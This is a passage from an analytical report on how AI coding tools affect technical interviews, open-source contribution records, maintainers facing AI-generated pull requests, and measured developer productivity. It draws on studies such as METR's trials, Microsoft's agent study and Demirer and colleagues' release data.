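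There is much less evidence for AI-assisted interviews. Newton writes that Canva's are "providing strong predictive signals about candidate performance" but gives no figures. Demir, who favours allowing AI, admits not knowing whether the new formats will predict long-term performance any better, and wants employers to measure it. GitLab planned to decide after at least three pilot interviews and feedback from the people involved. Three interviews can reveal confusing instructions, but they can't show whether high scorers become good engineers. The studies that Sackett and colleagues reviewed support using the same questions and scoring for everyone, but they predate ChatGPT, so they don't show whether any particular AI-assisted round works.

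A proper test would need far more people. An employer would need scores and later performance ratings for about 85 hires to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.30, and about 215 hires for a correlation of 0.19. Google and Meta hire enough engineers to do this within a year, but a startup does not. By the time the ratings came in, the AI tools would have changed, and the interview might no longer measure the same thing.

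Employers could find out sooner by giving the interview to their current engineers and comparing the scores with performance reviews. Meta's mock interviews could have provided this data if enough people volunteered. Volunteers may be unusually keen on AI, and none of them would have a job at stake, but even a rough comparison would be more informative than interviewers' impressions.

### Should employers allow AI?

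People who want to allow AI in interviews argue mainly that engineers use it at work. Shibu quotes Emily Cohen, head of people and operations at Cognition, which sells a coding agent, as saying that a ban was like "asking a kid to take a math test without a calculator". Newton says a ban is also getting harder to enforce, so Canva would rather see how candidates use AI than try to catch them using it.

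The calculator comparison supports both sides. Schools allow calculators in some exams and forbid them in others, depending on whether they want to test arithmetic. A coding agent also does more than a calculator, since it can choose the method as well as carry it out. When Canva proposed its new round, some of its engineers worried that the round would replace computer science with "vibe-coding sessions", in which people accept whatever the model writes. Canva replied that it still required technical depth but would assess it differently.

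Employers are divided over whether to allow AI in interviews. CoderPad, which sells software for coding interviews, found in a 2026 survey that 34% of hiring leaders did not allow AI in interviews and assessments. Demir, who cites the figure, cautions that a vendor's survey is not a precise measure of the industry. ZipRecruiter found that around 70% of a different group had moved tests to supervised sessions. The two findings are compatible, because an employer can ban AI in one round and allow it in another.

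An interview round that allows AI and one that doesn't can together predict job performance better than two similar rounds, if they measure partly different skills. In a hypothetical example where each round has a validity of 0.30, averaging two similar rounds whose scores correlate at 0.7 gives a validity of about 0.33. Averaging an AI round and a no-AI round whose scores correlate at only 0.3 gives about 0.37. The gain is modest but requires no extra interview time. Meta's and Jane Street's mixes of rounds could work this way.

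Banning AI without supervising candidates is the hardest policy to defend, because it puts those who obey at a disadvantage. Interviewers in The Pragmatic Engineer's survey reported that questions had become harder, which adds to the disadvantage if honest candidates must answer without AI. An employer who cannot supervise candidates would do better to let everyone use AI and spend the interview asking them to explain and change what they submitted.

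## Do open-source contributions still show what a programmer can do?

Employers can learn less from a public record of open-source work than they used to, because people can now submit plausible code to projects they don't understand. Maintainers are affected most, since they have to check the submissions. Some maintainers now look at who submitted the code before reading it, which makes it harder for unknown programmers to build a record.

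### Why employers read GitHub profiles

In *Some Simple Economics of Open Source* (2002), Josh Lerner and Jean Tirole argued that many skilled programmers write software for strangers without pay partly to advance their careers. A programmer gives up time now, and employers who see the work may offer a better job later. This motive is stronger when the right people can see the work, when effort makes a visible difference to it, and when good work is a reliable sign of talent. Open source does well on all three. Outsiders can see who wrote a component, whether it works, how hard the problem was and how cleverly the programmer solved it. With a company's private code, they usually see only the finished product of a whole team.

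Early research on recruiting supported this account. Jennifer Marlow and Laura Dabbish interviewed employers and job seekers for *Activity Traces and Signals in Software Developer Recruitment and Hiring* (2013). The employers considered a candidate's GitHub activity a better guide to skill and motivation than a résumé, partly because it was harder to fake. Anyone could claim to know a programming language, but the maintainers of a well-known project had to accept a candidate's change before it was added.

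AI weakens the career motive for contributing to open source most among the skilled programmers employers want to find. If employers give public contributions less weight, these programmers have less reason to spend a month of evenings on a difficult one. But sending fifty pull requests with a single instruction to an AI takes so little effort that even a small reward makes it worthwhile.

### Quick to write, slow to check

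Contributors once had to understand a project's code before changing it, and had to test and describe each change themselves, according to a maintainer of the smart-home project Home Assistant in May 2026 (Chiang, 2026, *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects in the AI era*). An AI agent can now do all of that in minutes, but a maintainer still has to understand the change to check it.

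Mitchell Hashimoto (mitchellh), who created the terminal program Ghostty, wrote in February 2026 that AI had "eliminated the natural barrier to entry" that let projects trust people by default. In *Open Source Maintainership in an LLM world*, Wiles (2026), an enthusiastic user of AI, also called the effort that contributing used to take a "natural gating mechanism". This barrier was always an imprecise test of skill. GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* describes it as a filter for engagement that did not guarantee quality and also kept people out.

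Andrew Lamb helps maintain Apache DataFusion, an open-source engine for querying data, and used to give every contributor a proper review. Anyone who had learned the project and its programming language well enough to open a pull request had shown commitment, and Lamb felt they deserved the same in return. In *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026*, Lamb (2026) describes how this stopped working. DataFusion had about 300 open pull requests in the summer of 2026 and 500 by mid-October. The number of people opening their first pull request each month more than tripled between June and October. One account opened 12 in under three hours.

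Much of this code works, but Lamb complains that it often solves the wrong problem, solves one that nobody has, or treats a symptom instead of the cause. For example, several contributors sent patches that each made DataFusion handle one more kind of nested query. Each patch caused new bugs that gave users wrong results, so the maintainers stopped accepting them and began designing a general solution. Someone who knew only the failing query could not have seen that the patches were a bad idea.

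Suppose, with invented numbers, that a maintainer has ten hours a week for reviews and each pull request takes an hour. Regular contributors send six a week, five of them useful, and newcomers send four, two of them useful. The maintainer reads all ten and merges the seven useful ones. Then, with AI, newcomers send 40 a week, four of them useful. A maintainer who picks ten of the 46 at random will find about two useful ones on average. One who reads the regulars' six first, and then four from newcomers, will average between five and six.

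The maintainer therefore has good reason to sort by sender, even though newcomers now send twice as much useful work as before. But a newcomer's pull request now has only a one-in-ten chance of being read, however good it is. There is some evidence of this in practice. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose, 2026) summarizes an analysis of 294 projects by Afroz and colleagues, who found that maintainers merged a smaller share of pull requests as the volume rose in 2025. The share fell further for one-time contributors than for others. This larger drop could mean maintainers neglected newcomers, newcomers' work got worse, or both.

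### What maintainers flag as slop

Raskin and colleagues also counted the pull requests that maintainers had marked as "slop", the usual word for low-quality AI output. They searched 10,000 popular, mature GitHub projects for pull requests with "slop" or a similar term, such as "ai spam", in a label or title. They found 1,959 and removed 173 unrelated ones after a manual check. The remaining 1,786 came from 1,074 people and affected 76 projects.

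Maintainers flagged almost no cases before the autumn of 2025. The monthly number rose from 62 in January 2026 to 342 in May, and stayed nearly as high in June (327) and July (335). The data end in July, so the peak may have come later. Two projects, Hugging Face's Transformers and the Python library Click, account for about 42% of the cases.

Maintainers merged only 11 of the 1,786 flagged pull requests, or 0.6%. Raskin and colleagues compare this with 85% in a large dataset from before AI coding tools, but much of the gap comes from how the sample was selected, since people rarely label a pull request slop and then merge it. More surprisingly, the median flagged pull request had a single commit and changed two files, the same as in the older dataset, so maintainers can't filter out slop by size.

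Only 14% of the authors disclosed that they had used AI, and another 1.6% admitted it after a maintainer asked. About 4% protested, some insisting that they had used no AI. Some may have been right, because maintainers can mistake a beginner's work for a model's.

| Reason the maintainer gave | Pull requests |
|---|---|
| None | 439 |
| Broke the project's AI policy | 141 |
| Changes made no sense | 122 |
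| Looked AI-generated | 117 |
| Added nothing of value | 92 |
| Broke other contribution rules | 88 |
| Author's profile | 82 |
| Duplicated another open pull request | 76 |
| Too little evidence of testing | 67 |
| Did not fix the problem | 64 |
| Failed to build | 42 |

Raskin and colleagues write that most cases came with no reason, but they count only 439 such cases, about a quarter of the total. Transformers and Click account for 339 of them. Among the cases with a stated reason, only 42 involved code that fails to build, which a computer can detect. Other reasons were that a change made no sense or added nothing of value, and a maintainer has to know the project to judge that.

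The study measures what maintainers chose to flag, which is a small part of all AI-written code. Rojas (2026) reports in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* that agents started more than 40% of all pull requests on the site in September 2026, up from 17% in March. Maintainers accept plenty of AI-assisted work without comment, and many reject poor work without using the word "slop". DataFusion, for instance, uses the label "Prolific Author" for people who send many pull requests with little apparent care, which the study's search terms would have missed. The study's count of 76 affected projects is therefore a minimum, and part of the increase it found may come from maintainers adopting a fashionable word.

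### Better reports and overworked maintainers

Curl, a tool for transferring data over networks, has an estimated thirty billion installations. From 2019 its maintainers ran a bug bounty, which paid people for reporting security vulnerabilities. These reports are contributions too, and a researcher can show an employer several confirmed reports.

In earlier years, more than 15% of the reports to curl's bug bounty described a real vulnerability. By July 2025 the figure for that year was about 5%, and roughly a fifth of submissions were AI slop, according to *Death by a thousand slops* by the project's leader, Stenberg (2025). The share describing a real vulnerability later fell below 5%. The news site LWN reports that Stenberg added a form asking people to declare AI use, but they stopped admitting it after three or four reports. He banned offenders, but they could return the next day with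 a new account. He eventually gave up on the bounty, and the project stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026.

Pull requests had not caused the same trouble. Chiang relays Stenberg's explanation that nobody at curl needs to look at a pull request until it has passed all 200 automated checks. Maintainers had no such filter for vulnerability reports and had to investigate each one themselves. The bounty also paid only for reports, so people hoping for easy money had less reason to send code.

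Reports soon nearly stopped. Stenberg (2026), in *curl security moves again*, was unsure whether this was due to the end of the payments or a temporary move to a different reporting system. Then reports returned, and their quality was much higher. According to Stenberg (2026), in *High-Quality Chaos*, curl was receiving about twice as many reports by April as in 2025, and 15% to 16% of them described real vulnerabilities. That share was three times as high as before, so there were about six times as many vulnerabilities to fix.

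Removing the reward probably drove away people who were guessing, but better AI models may explain more of the recovery. By then, almost every report showed signs of AI use. When Stenberg informally polled other maintainers, people from more than twenty projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, reported the same trend, and not all of those projects could have just closed a bounty. None of this evidence separates the two causes.

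The maintainers were soon under more pressure than before. In a May post that Willison (2026) quotes, Stenberg wrote that curl was getting more than one report a day and that his wife had raised concerns about his working hours. The team accepted no vulnerability reports in July, which Stenberg (2026) called possibly the project's best decision in a long while. Maintainers used some of the time to review neglected pull requests. Since October 26, people have had to report less serious vulnerabilities in public so that others can help assess them.

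By November, curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, nearly as many as the 87 that the bounty had produced in almost seven years. That is good news for curl's users, but employers can no longer treat a confirmed report as the same evidence of skill. A good report usually includes a short program that triggers the flaw. Writing one used to be a complicated part of a researcher's job, but Stenberg writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that it is now "just a prompt or two".

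Contributors may have to add little of their own to what an automated scan finds. In November, Anthropic's scanning service sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities. The maintainers confirmed five and classed another 36 as ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs, and the suggested fix for the remaining one would have created the flaw that the report described. If a person had submitted the same list in 2019, curl's maintainers would probably have considered that person highly skilled.

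### Judging the sender or judging the code

Projects have responded in several ways, and most of them tell maintainers something about either the sender or the code.

| Response | What it depends on | Effect on a capable newcomer | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vouching | Sender | Must first convince someone at the project | Careless work from people with approval |
| Closed contributions | Sender | Cannot propose code | Mistakes by insiders |
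| Limit on open pull requests | Number already open | Little, for someone with one or two changes | Poor work, a few pieces at a time |
| Exemption for older accounts | Sender | None until the account is old enough | Bulk submissions from old accounts |
| Exemption for past merges | Sender's earlier code | None until the project has merged enough of their work | Careless work from people with a record |
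| Ban on AI-written code | How the sender wrote the code | Must work without AI, and may face false suspicion | AI-written code that nobody recognizes |
| Automated tests | Code | Same tests as everyone else | Working code that the project doesn't need |

Hashimoto's answer was Vouch, a system in which people can't contribute to a project until someone on the project vouches for them. According to It's FOSS's *Mitchell Hashimoto Launches 'Vouch' to Fight AI Slop in Open Source Ecosystem*, only people with permission to change a project's code can vouch, and those they approve can't approve others. A project can also block bad contributors by "denouncing" them. Vouch stores the names in a plain text file that other software can read.

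A newcomer must therefore make a good impression before a maintainer will consider their code, perhaps by discussing a bug sensibly. This takes little effort for a serious contributor but is tedious for someone who wants to contribute to fifty projects at once. Hashimoto hopes that projects with similar values will share their lists automatically. A good contributor would then have to prove themselves only once, but an unfair denunciation could also spread to other projects.

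GitHub now lets projects restrict pull requests. Since February 2026, a project has been able to accept them only from collaborators it has already added, or turn them off entirely. In June GitHub added a limit on how many pull requests an outsider can have open at once, and in August it let organizations apply one limit to all their projects. According to GitHub's *Set pull request limits at the organization level* (2026), anyone who reaches the limit must close a pull request or get one merged before opening another. Drafts don't count toward the limit, and maintainers can exempt people they trust.

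The limit comes close to meeting Spence's condition for a useful signal, because it burdens careless people more than careful ones. It doesn't affect a newcomer with one carefully prepared change, but someone whose agent produces twelve in an afternoon must choose among them. DataFusion set its limit at three, and Lamb writes that people's choices and the reasons they give help maintainers decide where to spend their time. But the limit applies to each account, so a determined person can get around it by opening more than one.

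It also holds back productive regular contributors who lack permission to change the code directly. According to Chiang, projects have been able since October 28 to automatically exempt people whose accounts have reached a set age or who have had a set number of pull requests merged by the project. An account's age is almost no evidence of skill, since someone who signed up in 2019 and never wrote any code would qualify. Past merges are better evidence because a maintainer has approved the person's earlier work. But if a project sets the required number low, a few corrected typos might be enough, which gives people who want the exemption a reason to send them.

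Relatively few major open-source projects ban AI outright. Chiang cites a site that tracks their AI policies. In November 2026 it listed 221 projects, of which 24 banned AI-generated contributions. Most of the others accept them on conditions, such as disclosure or human review. Continue's *We're Losing Open Contribution* (2026) quotes Hashimoto's January rule for Ghostty, which let people use AI only for work on issues (reported problems or requests) that the project had already accepted.

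Bans and disclosure rules, like bans in unsupervised interviews, depend on people being honest about using AI. Contributors who admit using it attract extra suspicion, while others keep quiet, as curl's reporters did. A ban can still save time if it lets a maintainer close an obviously generated pull request without arguing about its merits.

### Making the sender do more of the checking

Automated tests are the fairest of these filters for newcomers because they apply the same checks to a stranger's code as to a regular's. They also require money and computing time. At the worst point of DataFusion's flood, tests took more than seven hours to start. The project then moved them to contributors' own copies of the code, where they use the contributors' allowance of computing time, and the wait fell to minutes.

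The reasons for flagging slop suggest that tests can't replace a maintainer's judgment. AI models can review code for more than whether it runs, and GitHub introduced such a reviewer in 2025. In *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?*, Tunc (2026) found that people's pull requests moved through review faster in projects that adopted it. But those projects also received far more pull requests at first. The number from humans later declined, while the increase from bots lasted, and bots' pull requests took longer to review and merge. Tunc concludes that, on balance, the tool added to maintainers' work.

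Another approach is to have someone check AI output before a maintainer sees it. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a trial in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects. Two large companies can afford to do this. An individual contributor who did the same work would show some of the understanding that a pull request used to require, but the maintainer would need a way to confirm that the contributor had done it.

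Lamb gets some of that confirmation by asking questions. One contributor sent a change of 1,526 added lines, full of long and confusing comments. Lamb asked the contributor several times to read the comments and rewrite them in their own words, and the change shrank to 1,164 lines. Another change went from more than 1,200 changed lines to 191, which made the new behavior much easier to see. This works well, but it takes reviewers' time, which was already scarce.

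### Trusted accounts can still do harm

Judging the sender reduces the number of poor submissions, but it doesn't make the code safe. Chiang points out that in two well-known attacks, the malicious releases came from accounts that projects already trusted. In the xz attack, discovered in 2024, someone spent about two years making useful contributions to a compression library, gained the right to publish releases, and then hid a backdoor in one. The Shai-Hulud worm stole developers' credentials and used them to publish infected versions of their software.

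Vouching would not have stopped either attack, because the xz attacker had earned approval and the worm used accounts whose owners had earned it honestly. An exemption for past merges would also have covered both the attacker and those accounts. Chiang argues that projects need more code reviewers and tighter control over who can publish code. An attacker has more reason to be patient than an ordinary contributor, so a long and helpful record is weaker evidence of good intentions when the software is valuable enough to attack.

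### Reading a contribution record now

Employers can no longer learn much from the amount of activity on a GitHub profile. Some accounts in Lamb's data had submitted more than 500 pull requests, and commit counts and lists of languages are just as easy to inflate. A merged pull request is still more informative than an open one because a maintainer had to accept it, but how much more depends on the project. Lamb warns that maintainers increasingly approve changes apparently because a coding agent approved them. Such a merge may involve very little human judgment.

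The discussion under a pull request can show more than the code, such as whether the contributor answered objections, dropped a bad idea or returned months later to fix a bug. But a model may have written these replies too, and DataFusion's maintainers now close some pull requests because the answers are plainly unedited agent output. An employer can address this by choosing one merged change and asking the candidate in person what the reviewer objected to and what the candidate would do differently.

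Work other than writing code may become better evidence of a programmer's skill. GitHub suggests giving more credit to people who consistently sort incoming issues, and Chiang wants projects to recognize reviews and clear descriptions of problems as contributions. Someone who regularly catches mistakes in other people's changes shows the skill that maintainers are short of. But if employers started counting reviews, people would have agents write those too, so an employer would need to read a few and check whether the maintainers acted on them.

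## How much more software do engineers produce with AI?

An employer who can no longer judge engineers by effort could judge them by output instead, such as the number of pull requests or releases. That works only if the number tracks finished, useful work. AI raises almost every measure of output, but by very different amounts. In the largest study so far, coding agents that work beside a developer raised the lines of code changed per week by 741% and the number of releases by 20%.

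Researchers don't agree on what to measure. In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, Wittig and Mailach (2026) reviewed the research on AI coding assistants and found 187 different measures of productivity and related outcomes. A typical study used about five. Studies that seem to contradict each other have often measured different things.

### Early trials

*The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023) reports the first well-known trial. Developers were given a small task, which was to write a web server in JavaScript as quickly as they could. Those with GitHub Copilot, then an autocomplete tool, finished 55.8% faster.

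Workplace trials found smaller gains. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (not the Cui who studied Freelancer.com) ran three field experiments with 4,867 developers. Those with the AI tool completed 26% more tasks, and less experienced developers gained more, according to a summary in *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026). *How much does AI impact development speed?* (2024) reports another trial, inside a company, in which developers with AI were about 21% faster.

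### Slower, but convinced they were faster

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, tested a harder case in early 2025. It recruited 16 experienced open-source developers, who listed 246 real tasks from mature projects they knew well. For each task, METR randomly decided whether the developer could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%).

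*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) reports that the developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24% and, after finishing, still believed it had cut their time by 20%. One possible explanation is that AI made the work less tiring but no quicker. An engineer who tells an interviewer that AI has made them much faster may therefore be sincerely mistaken.

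Later surveys have the same weakness. In METR's (2026) survey of 349 technical workers, the median answers were that AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, but METR gives reasons to doubt that the effect is so large. The survey distinguished value from speed, defined as the difference in how long tasks take. If an engineer uses an agent to build a dashboard in one hour instead of ten, the work is ten times as fast, but the gain in value is close to zero if the dashboard was never worth more than an hour of the engineer's time.

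### When developers refuse to work without AI

METR's result applied to the tools of early 2025, so the group started a second trial that August. It included 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks across 143 repositories (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026, *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*).

| Group | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
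|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

A minus sign means tasks took less time. Both intervals in the second trial include zero, so both groups' results are consistent with AI having no effect.

The first trial estimated that developers took 19% more time per task with AI, while the later estimate for returning developers was 18% less time. In the same hours, a developer would finish about 16% fewer tasks with AI at the first estimate and about 22% more at the second. Some accounts miss this change of direction, including *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, which describes the returning developers' result as "essentially unchanged" from the first trial, probably because 18% and 19% look alike.

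Becker and colleagues think the true gain was probably larger than these figures, because many developers no longer wanted to do half of their work without AI. Some refused to take part. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks that they did not want to risk having to do without AI. One said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

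In a made-up example, a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand. AI saves one hour on each of six tasks and six hours on each of the other four, so it saves 30 of the 100 hours, or 30%. If the developer submits only the first six tasks, the trial measures a saving of six hours in 60, or 10%. Random assignment can't correct this, because the tasks on which AI saves the most time never enter the trial.

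Developers could also abandon a task after METR assigned it. One developer completed none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. If developers abandoned the slowest of these tasks, the completed ones would make working without AI look faster than it is.

METR had cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made these problems worse by giving developers less reason to work without AI. Time had also become harder to measure, since some developers worked on something else while an agent ran. Some wrote more tests or documentation when they could use AI, and a comparison of hours leaves out that extra work.

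The measured speed-up may be too low because developers held back some tasks. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalyzed the results and estimated a speed-up of 6% overall, but 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. If they expected AI to shorten the withheld tasks even more, including those tasks would have raised the average. But even 12% is far below the gains that many developers report.

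### Comparing one model with another

Researchers who can't find people willing to work without AI can compare an older model with a newer one, as *we need to get serious about uplift studies* suggests. METR tried this in a pilot in November 2026. It randomly gave participants either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, and all of them had eight hours of active work to make the same AI training script run faster. According to METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that the others reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

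Giving everyone the same task prevents people from holding back tasks where AI helps most. But the pilot compares one model with another, so it doesn't measure the total gain from using AI. It also used a single task with a numerical score. Models are especially good at such tasks, as Anthropic found with its take-home test, and a speed-up on one may not carry over to a job that also involves deciding what to build.

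A natural experiment found no clear gain from Fable 5 in everyday work. On June 12, 2026, a US export control directive cut off access to the model for 19 days, and most of its users switched to Claude Opus 4.8. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) compared the GitHub activity of 297 of these users with that of 8,908 developers who used Opus 4.8 and never Fable 5. The share of pull requests merged within a week was 1.4 percentage points higher with Fable 5 (interval −1.4 to +4.3). Hua also found that developers who upgraded to other new Claude models during 2026 merged 2.4% more pull requests a week than developers who did not switch (interval −4.9% to +10.2%).

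The title overstates this evidence. Developers who upgraded were already getting 94.5% of their pull requests merged, so a better model could barely raise that share. The interval for the weekly number includes gains of up to 10%. Fable 5 was also available for only three days before the suspension, and after it came back, only 27% of the group's pull requests named it. A large benefit on a few difficult tasks could easily go undetected.

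In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, Hua found that 95% were merged by the person who wrote them, and 90% had no approval from anyone else. This may be the more useful finding for employers, because it means that a merge in public records like these rarely shows that anyone else accepted the work.

### Merged pull requests at Microsoft

Counts from inside a company avoid some of these problems. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) studied Microsoft engineers who began using Claude Code or GitHub's Copilot CLI, two agents that developers control by typing commands. It compared how many pull requests were merged by engineers who used either tool in the week of January 5, 2026, with how many they were predicted to merge without the tools, based on the trend among engineers who used neither. Over the next four months, the adopters merged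 24% more than predicted, with an interval from 14.5% to 33.7%.

The gain was 29% in February and 20% in March and April, a difference that could be due to chance. An earlier study of open-source projects that adopted Cursor found that their gain disappeared within a few months. At Microsoft, the gain lasted at least until the study ended, and was in addition to anything engineers already gained from Copilot's autocomplete and chat.

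The adopters chose to use the tools, so they may have been more productive that spring anyway. The researchers repeated the analysis with a false starting date in October 2025 and found no effect (−1.1%). This makes a long-standing difference between the groups less likely, but a project that happened to get busy in January could still bias the comparison. The three researchers work for Microsoft, which owns GitHub and sells one of the tools.

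In weeks when engineers used AI coding tools on five or more days, they merged 50% more pull requests than in their own weeks without any use. This doesn't show that daily use causes a 50% gain, because engineers with a lot of coding to do that week have more reason to open the tools. Pull requests also vary in size, so an engineer who splits one change into three will appear to have done more.

### From lines of code to releases

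A pull request is an intermediate product, and users benefit only when the software reaches them. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) therefore measures AI's effect at several stages, using data on more than 100,000 developers. It identifies adopters from Microsoft's records of Copilot use and from traces that other agents leave on GitHub, such as a configuration file for Claude Code.

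The economists paired each adopter with a developer who never adopted the tool and had been similarly active during the previous 12 weeks. They took the second developer's data from exactly one year earlier because, by 2025, many people who seemed not to use AI were probably using it privately, which would have made the adopters' gains look too small. People often try a new tool when they are already busy, so the paired developer also had to have opened a pull request on the matching date.

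They then compared how much each person's weekly output had changed from their own earlier average. The table shows the effects 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. The figures for agents working alone come from a simpler before-and-after comparison and count only what the agents produced.

| Weekly output | Autocomplete | Agent beside the developer | Agent working alone | Sum of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
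| Lines of code changed | +228.2% | +741.3% | +658.3% | +1,627.8% |
| Files changed | +50.8% | +187.0% | +52.4% | +290.2% |
| Commits | +35.9% | +109.1% | +33.6% | +178.6% |
| Pull requests opened | +11.0% | +65.5% | +71.8% | +148.3% |
| Projects worked on | +13.6% | +25.5% | +13.8% | +52.9% |
| Releases | +10.2% | +20.3% | – | +30.5% |

The paper's headline gains of 180% in commits, 50% in projects and 30% in releases are the rounded sums in the last column, which add the effects of all three generations of tools. The autocomplete estimate comes from people who adopted Copilot in 2022, and the agent estimates come from people who adopted agents in 2025. No developer in the study went from no AI to all three generations and nearly tripled their commits. For a company that already uses autocomplete and is considering agents, the separate columns are more relevant.

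To test whether the gains simply reflect bursts of activity, Demirer and colleagues repeated the analysis for two tools without AI. Subscribers to GitHub Pro, a paid account, were briefly more active but showed no lasting gain. Adopters of Docker, which packages software so that it runs the same way on any computer, showed a lasting gain of about 23% in commits. Some of that may be a real benefit of Docker, but even if it were all bias, it would explain only a small part of the 109% gain from agents working beside developers. The 20% gain in releases is less certain, because a much smaller bias could account for it.

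The percentages also give a lot of weight to people who write little code. Suppose one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another from 100 to 110. Their average gain is 55%, but together they produce only 11% more. In the study, agents working beside developers raised commits by 217% among the least active quarter of developers and by 62% among the most active. A company whose engineers code all day should therefore expect a gain closer to 62%.

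Whether these gains seem to narrow the gap between developers depends on whether an employer compares their commits by ratio or by difference. The least active quarter averaged 0.4 commits a week and the most active quarter 20.7. Applying the percentage gains to those averages gives about 1.3 and 33.5. The most active developers then have about 26 times as many commits as the least active, down from 52 times, but their lead grows from about 20 commits a week to 32.

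### Does the shrinking gain show a bottleneck?

Demirer and colleagues argue that the gains shrink because people are still needed at the later stages to decide whether the code fits, combine it with other changes and prepare a version for users. This is the review bottleneck, where the time people need to check code limits how much software gets finished.

If agents write longer code to do the same job, that would inflate the number of lines, and probably of files, but not of commits or pull requests. It therefore doesn't explain why the gain falls from 109% for commits to 20% for releases. Developers might also make smaller commits with AI, but the average number of lines per commit did not fall.

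The study counts releases without measuring what is in them, so it could miss a real gain in finished software. A project that publishes a new version every month will have twelve releases a year even if each contains twice as many improvements as before. The study also measures each person's change relative to their earlier average, which is impossible if that average was zero. The release figures therefore exclude most developers, including anyone who published their first release with AI's help.

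The product-level results also vary by agent. Claude Code adopters published 29% more releases, while adopters of GitHub's and OpenAI's agents showed no detectable gain. The tools may differ, or Claude Code may have attracted better programmers. The Microsoft study gives a reason to suspect that the users matter, because the order was reversed there. Engineers merged 25% more pull requests in weeks when they used GitHub's Copilot CLI and only 11% more in weeks when they used Claude Code. An employer can't infer how productive someone is from the brand of agent they use.

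### More apps, but no more use

Counts of new apps provide a check that doesn't depend on how developers divide up their work. According to Demirer and colleagues, between 30,000 and 50,000 new iPhone and iPad apps appeared each month from 2023 to early 2025. By April 2026 the number was about 100,000. New extensions for the Chrome browser rose from around 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000 by mid-2026. On Google Play, the number of new apps recovered from 42,000 to about 60,000 after a long decline. SourceForge, an older site for desktop software, showed no acceleration.

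Total use of new apps did not rise. The total number of ratings or downloads that each month's new apps received in their first three months was flat or falling on Apple's, Google's and Chrome's stores. Among new apps for Apple devices, the share with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%. The extra apps might be worse, or people might have no more time to discover and try new apps than before. The data can't distinguish between these explanations.

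Some users may have found a new app that suits them better, even if they spend no more time on apps overall, so the economists go too far when they conclude that the new apps are not giving people better choices either. If the number of new apps doubled while the share with at least ten ratings fell from 21% to 14%, the number that reached ten ratings would still rise by a third. Ratings and downloads also don't cover software that companies build for themselves, which many engineers work on.

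A published app is therefore weak evidence that someone can make software people want. An employer would learn more from whether anybody kept using the app and what the candidate changed in response to complaints.

### Why unlimited code might add only 26%

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. At zero, the two are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. Above 1, enough of one can make up for a shortage of the other. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of about 0.25 between code from an earlier stage and human effort at the next one, which makes the two poor substitutes.

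To see what this implies, suppose that finished output depends equally on code and on the human effort needed to turn it into a product. Set both to 1 before AI. With an elasticity of 0.25, their formula becomes

output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

The exponent −3 comes from (0.25 − 1) / 0.25. Before AI, output is 1. If AI triples the code while human effort stays the same, the sum in brackets becomes 0.5 × 3⁻³ + 0.5, or about 0.519. Raising that to the power −1/3 gives 1.24, so three times as much code produces 24% more output.

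Adding still more code hardly helps, because output can't rise by more than 26% unless human effort increases too. As the amount of code grows without limit, its term shrinks to zero and the sum in brackets falls to 0.5, which gives 1.26.

The limit depends heavily on the elasticity.

| Elasticity | Output gain from three times the code | Output gain from unlimited code |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 24% | 26% |
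| 0.5 | 50% | 100% |
| 0.75 | 65% | 700% |
| 1 | 73% | no limit |

Whether the elasticity is 0.5 or 0.75 makes a modest difference with today's tools, which have increased code severalfold, but would make an enormous one with future tools that could produce almost any amount of code.

The equal weights are only an illustration. To estimate the real ones, the economists fitted the formula to the autocomplete results, because autocomplete helps only with writing lines. The best fit gave a weight of 0.75 to material from the previous stage and 0.25 to human effort. With these weights, unlimited lines of code could raise the next stage's output by 59%, more than in the example. But the gain shrinks at each of the five steps from lines of code to releases, so the formula predicts only about 9% more releases, even with unlimited code.

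Agents working beside developers raised releases by 20%, more than double that limit. If the model is roughly right, these agents must help with more than writing code. Demirer and colleagues reach the same conclusion because files, commits and pull requests also rose much more than the formula predicts for a tool that only writes code.

The economists call their model's estimates suggestive. They fitted two numbers to five results and assumed that every stage works the same way, although combining files into a commit is very different from deciding to publish a release. If, for the reasons above, releases understate how much finished software people produce, the true elasticity is probably higher than 0.25.

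### What would loosen the limit

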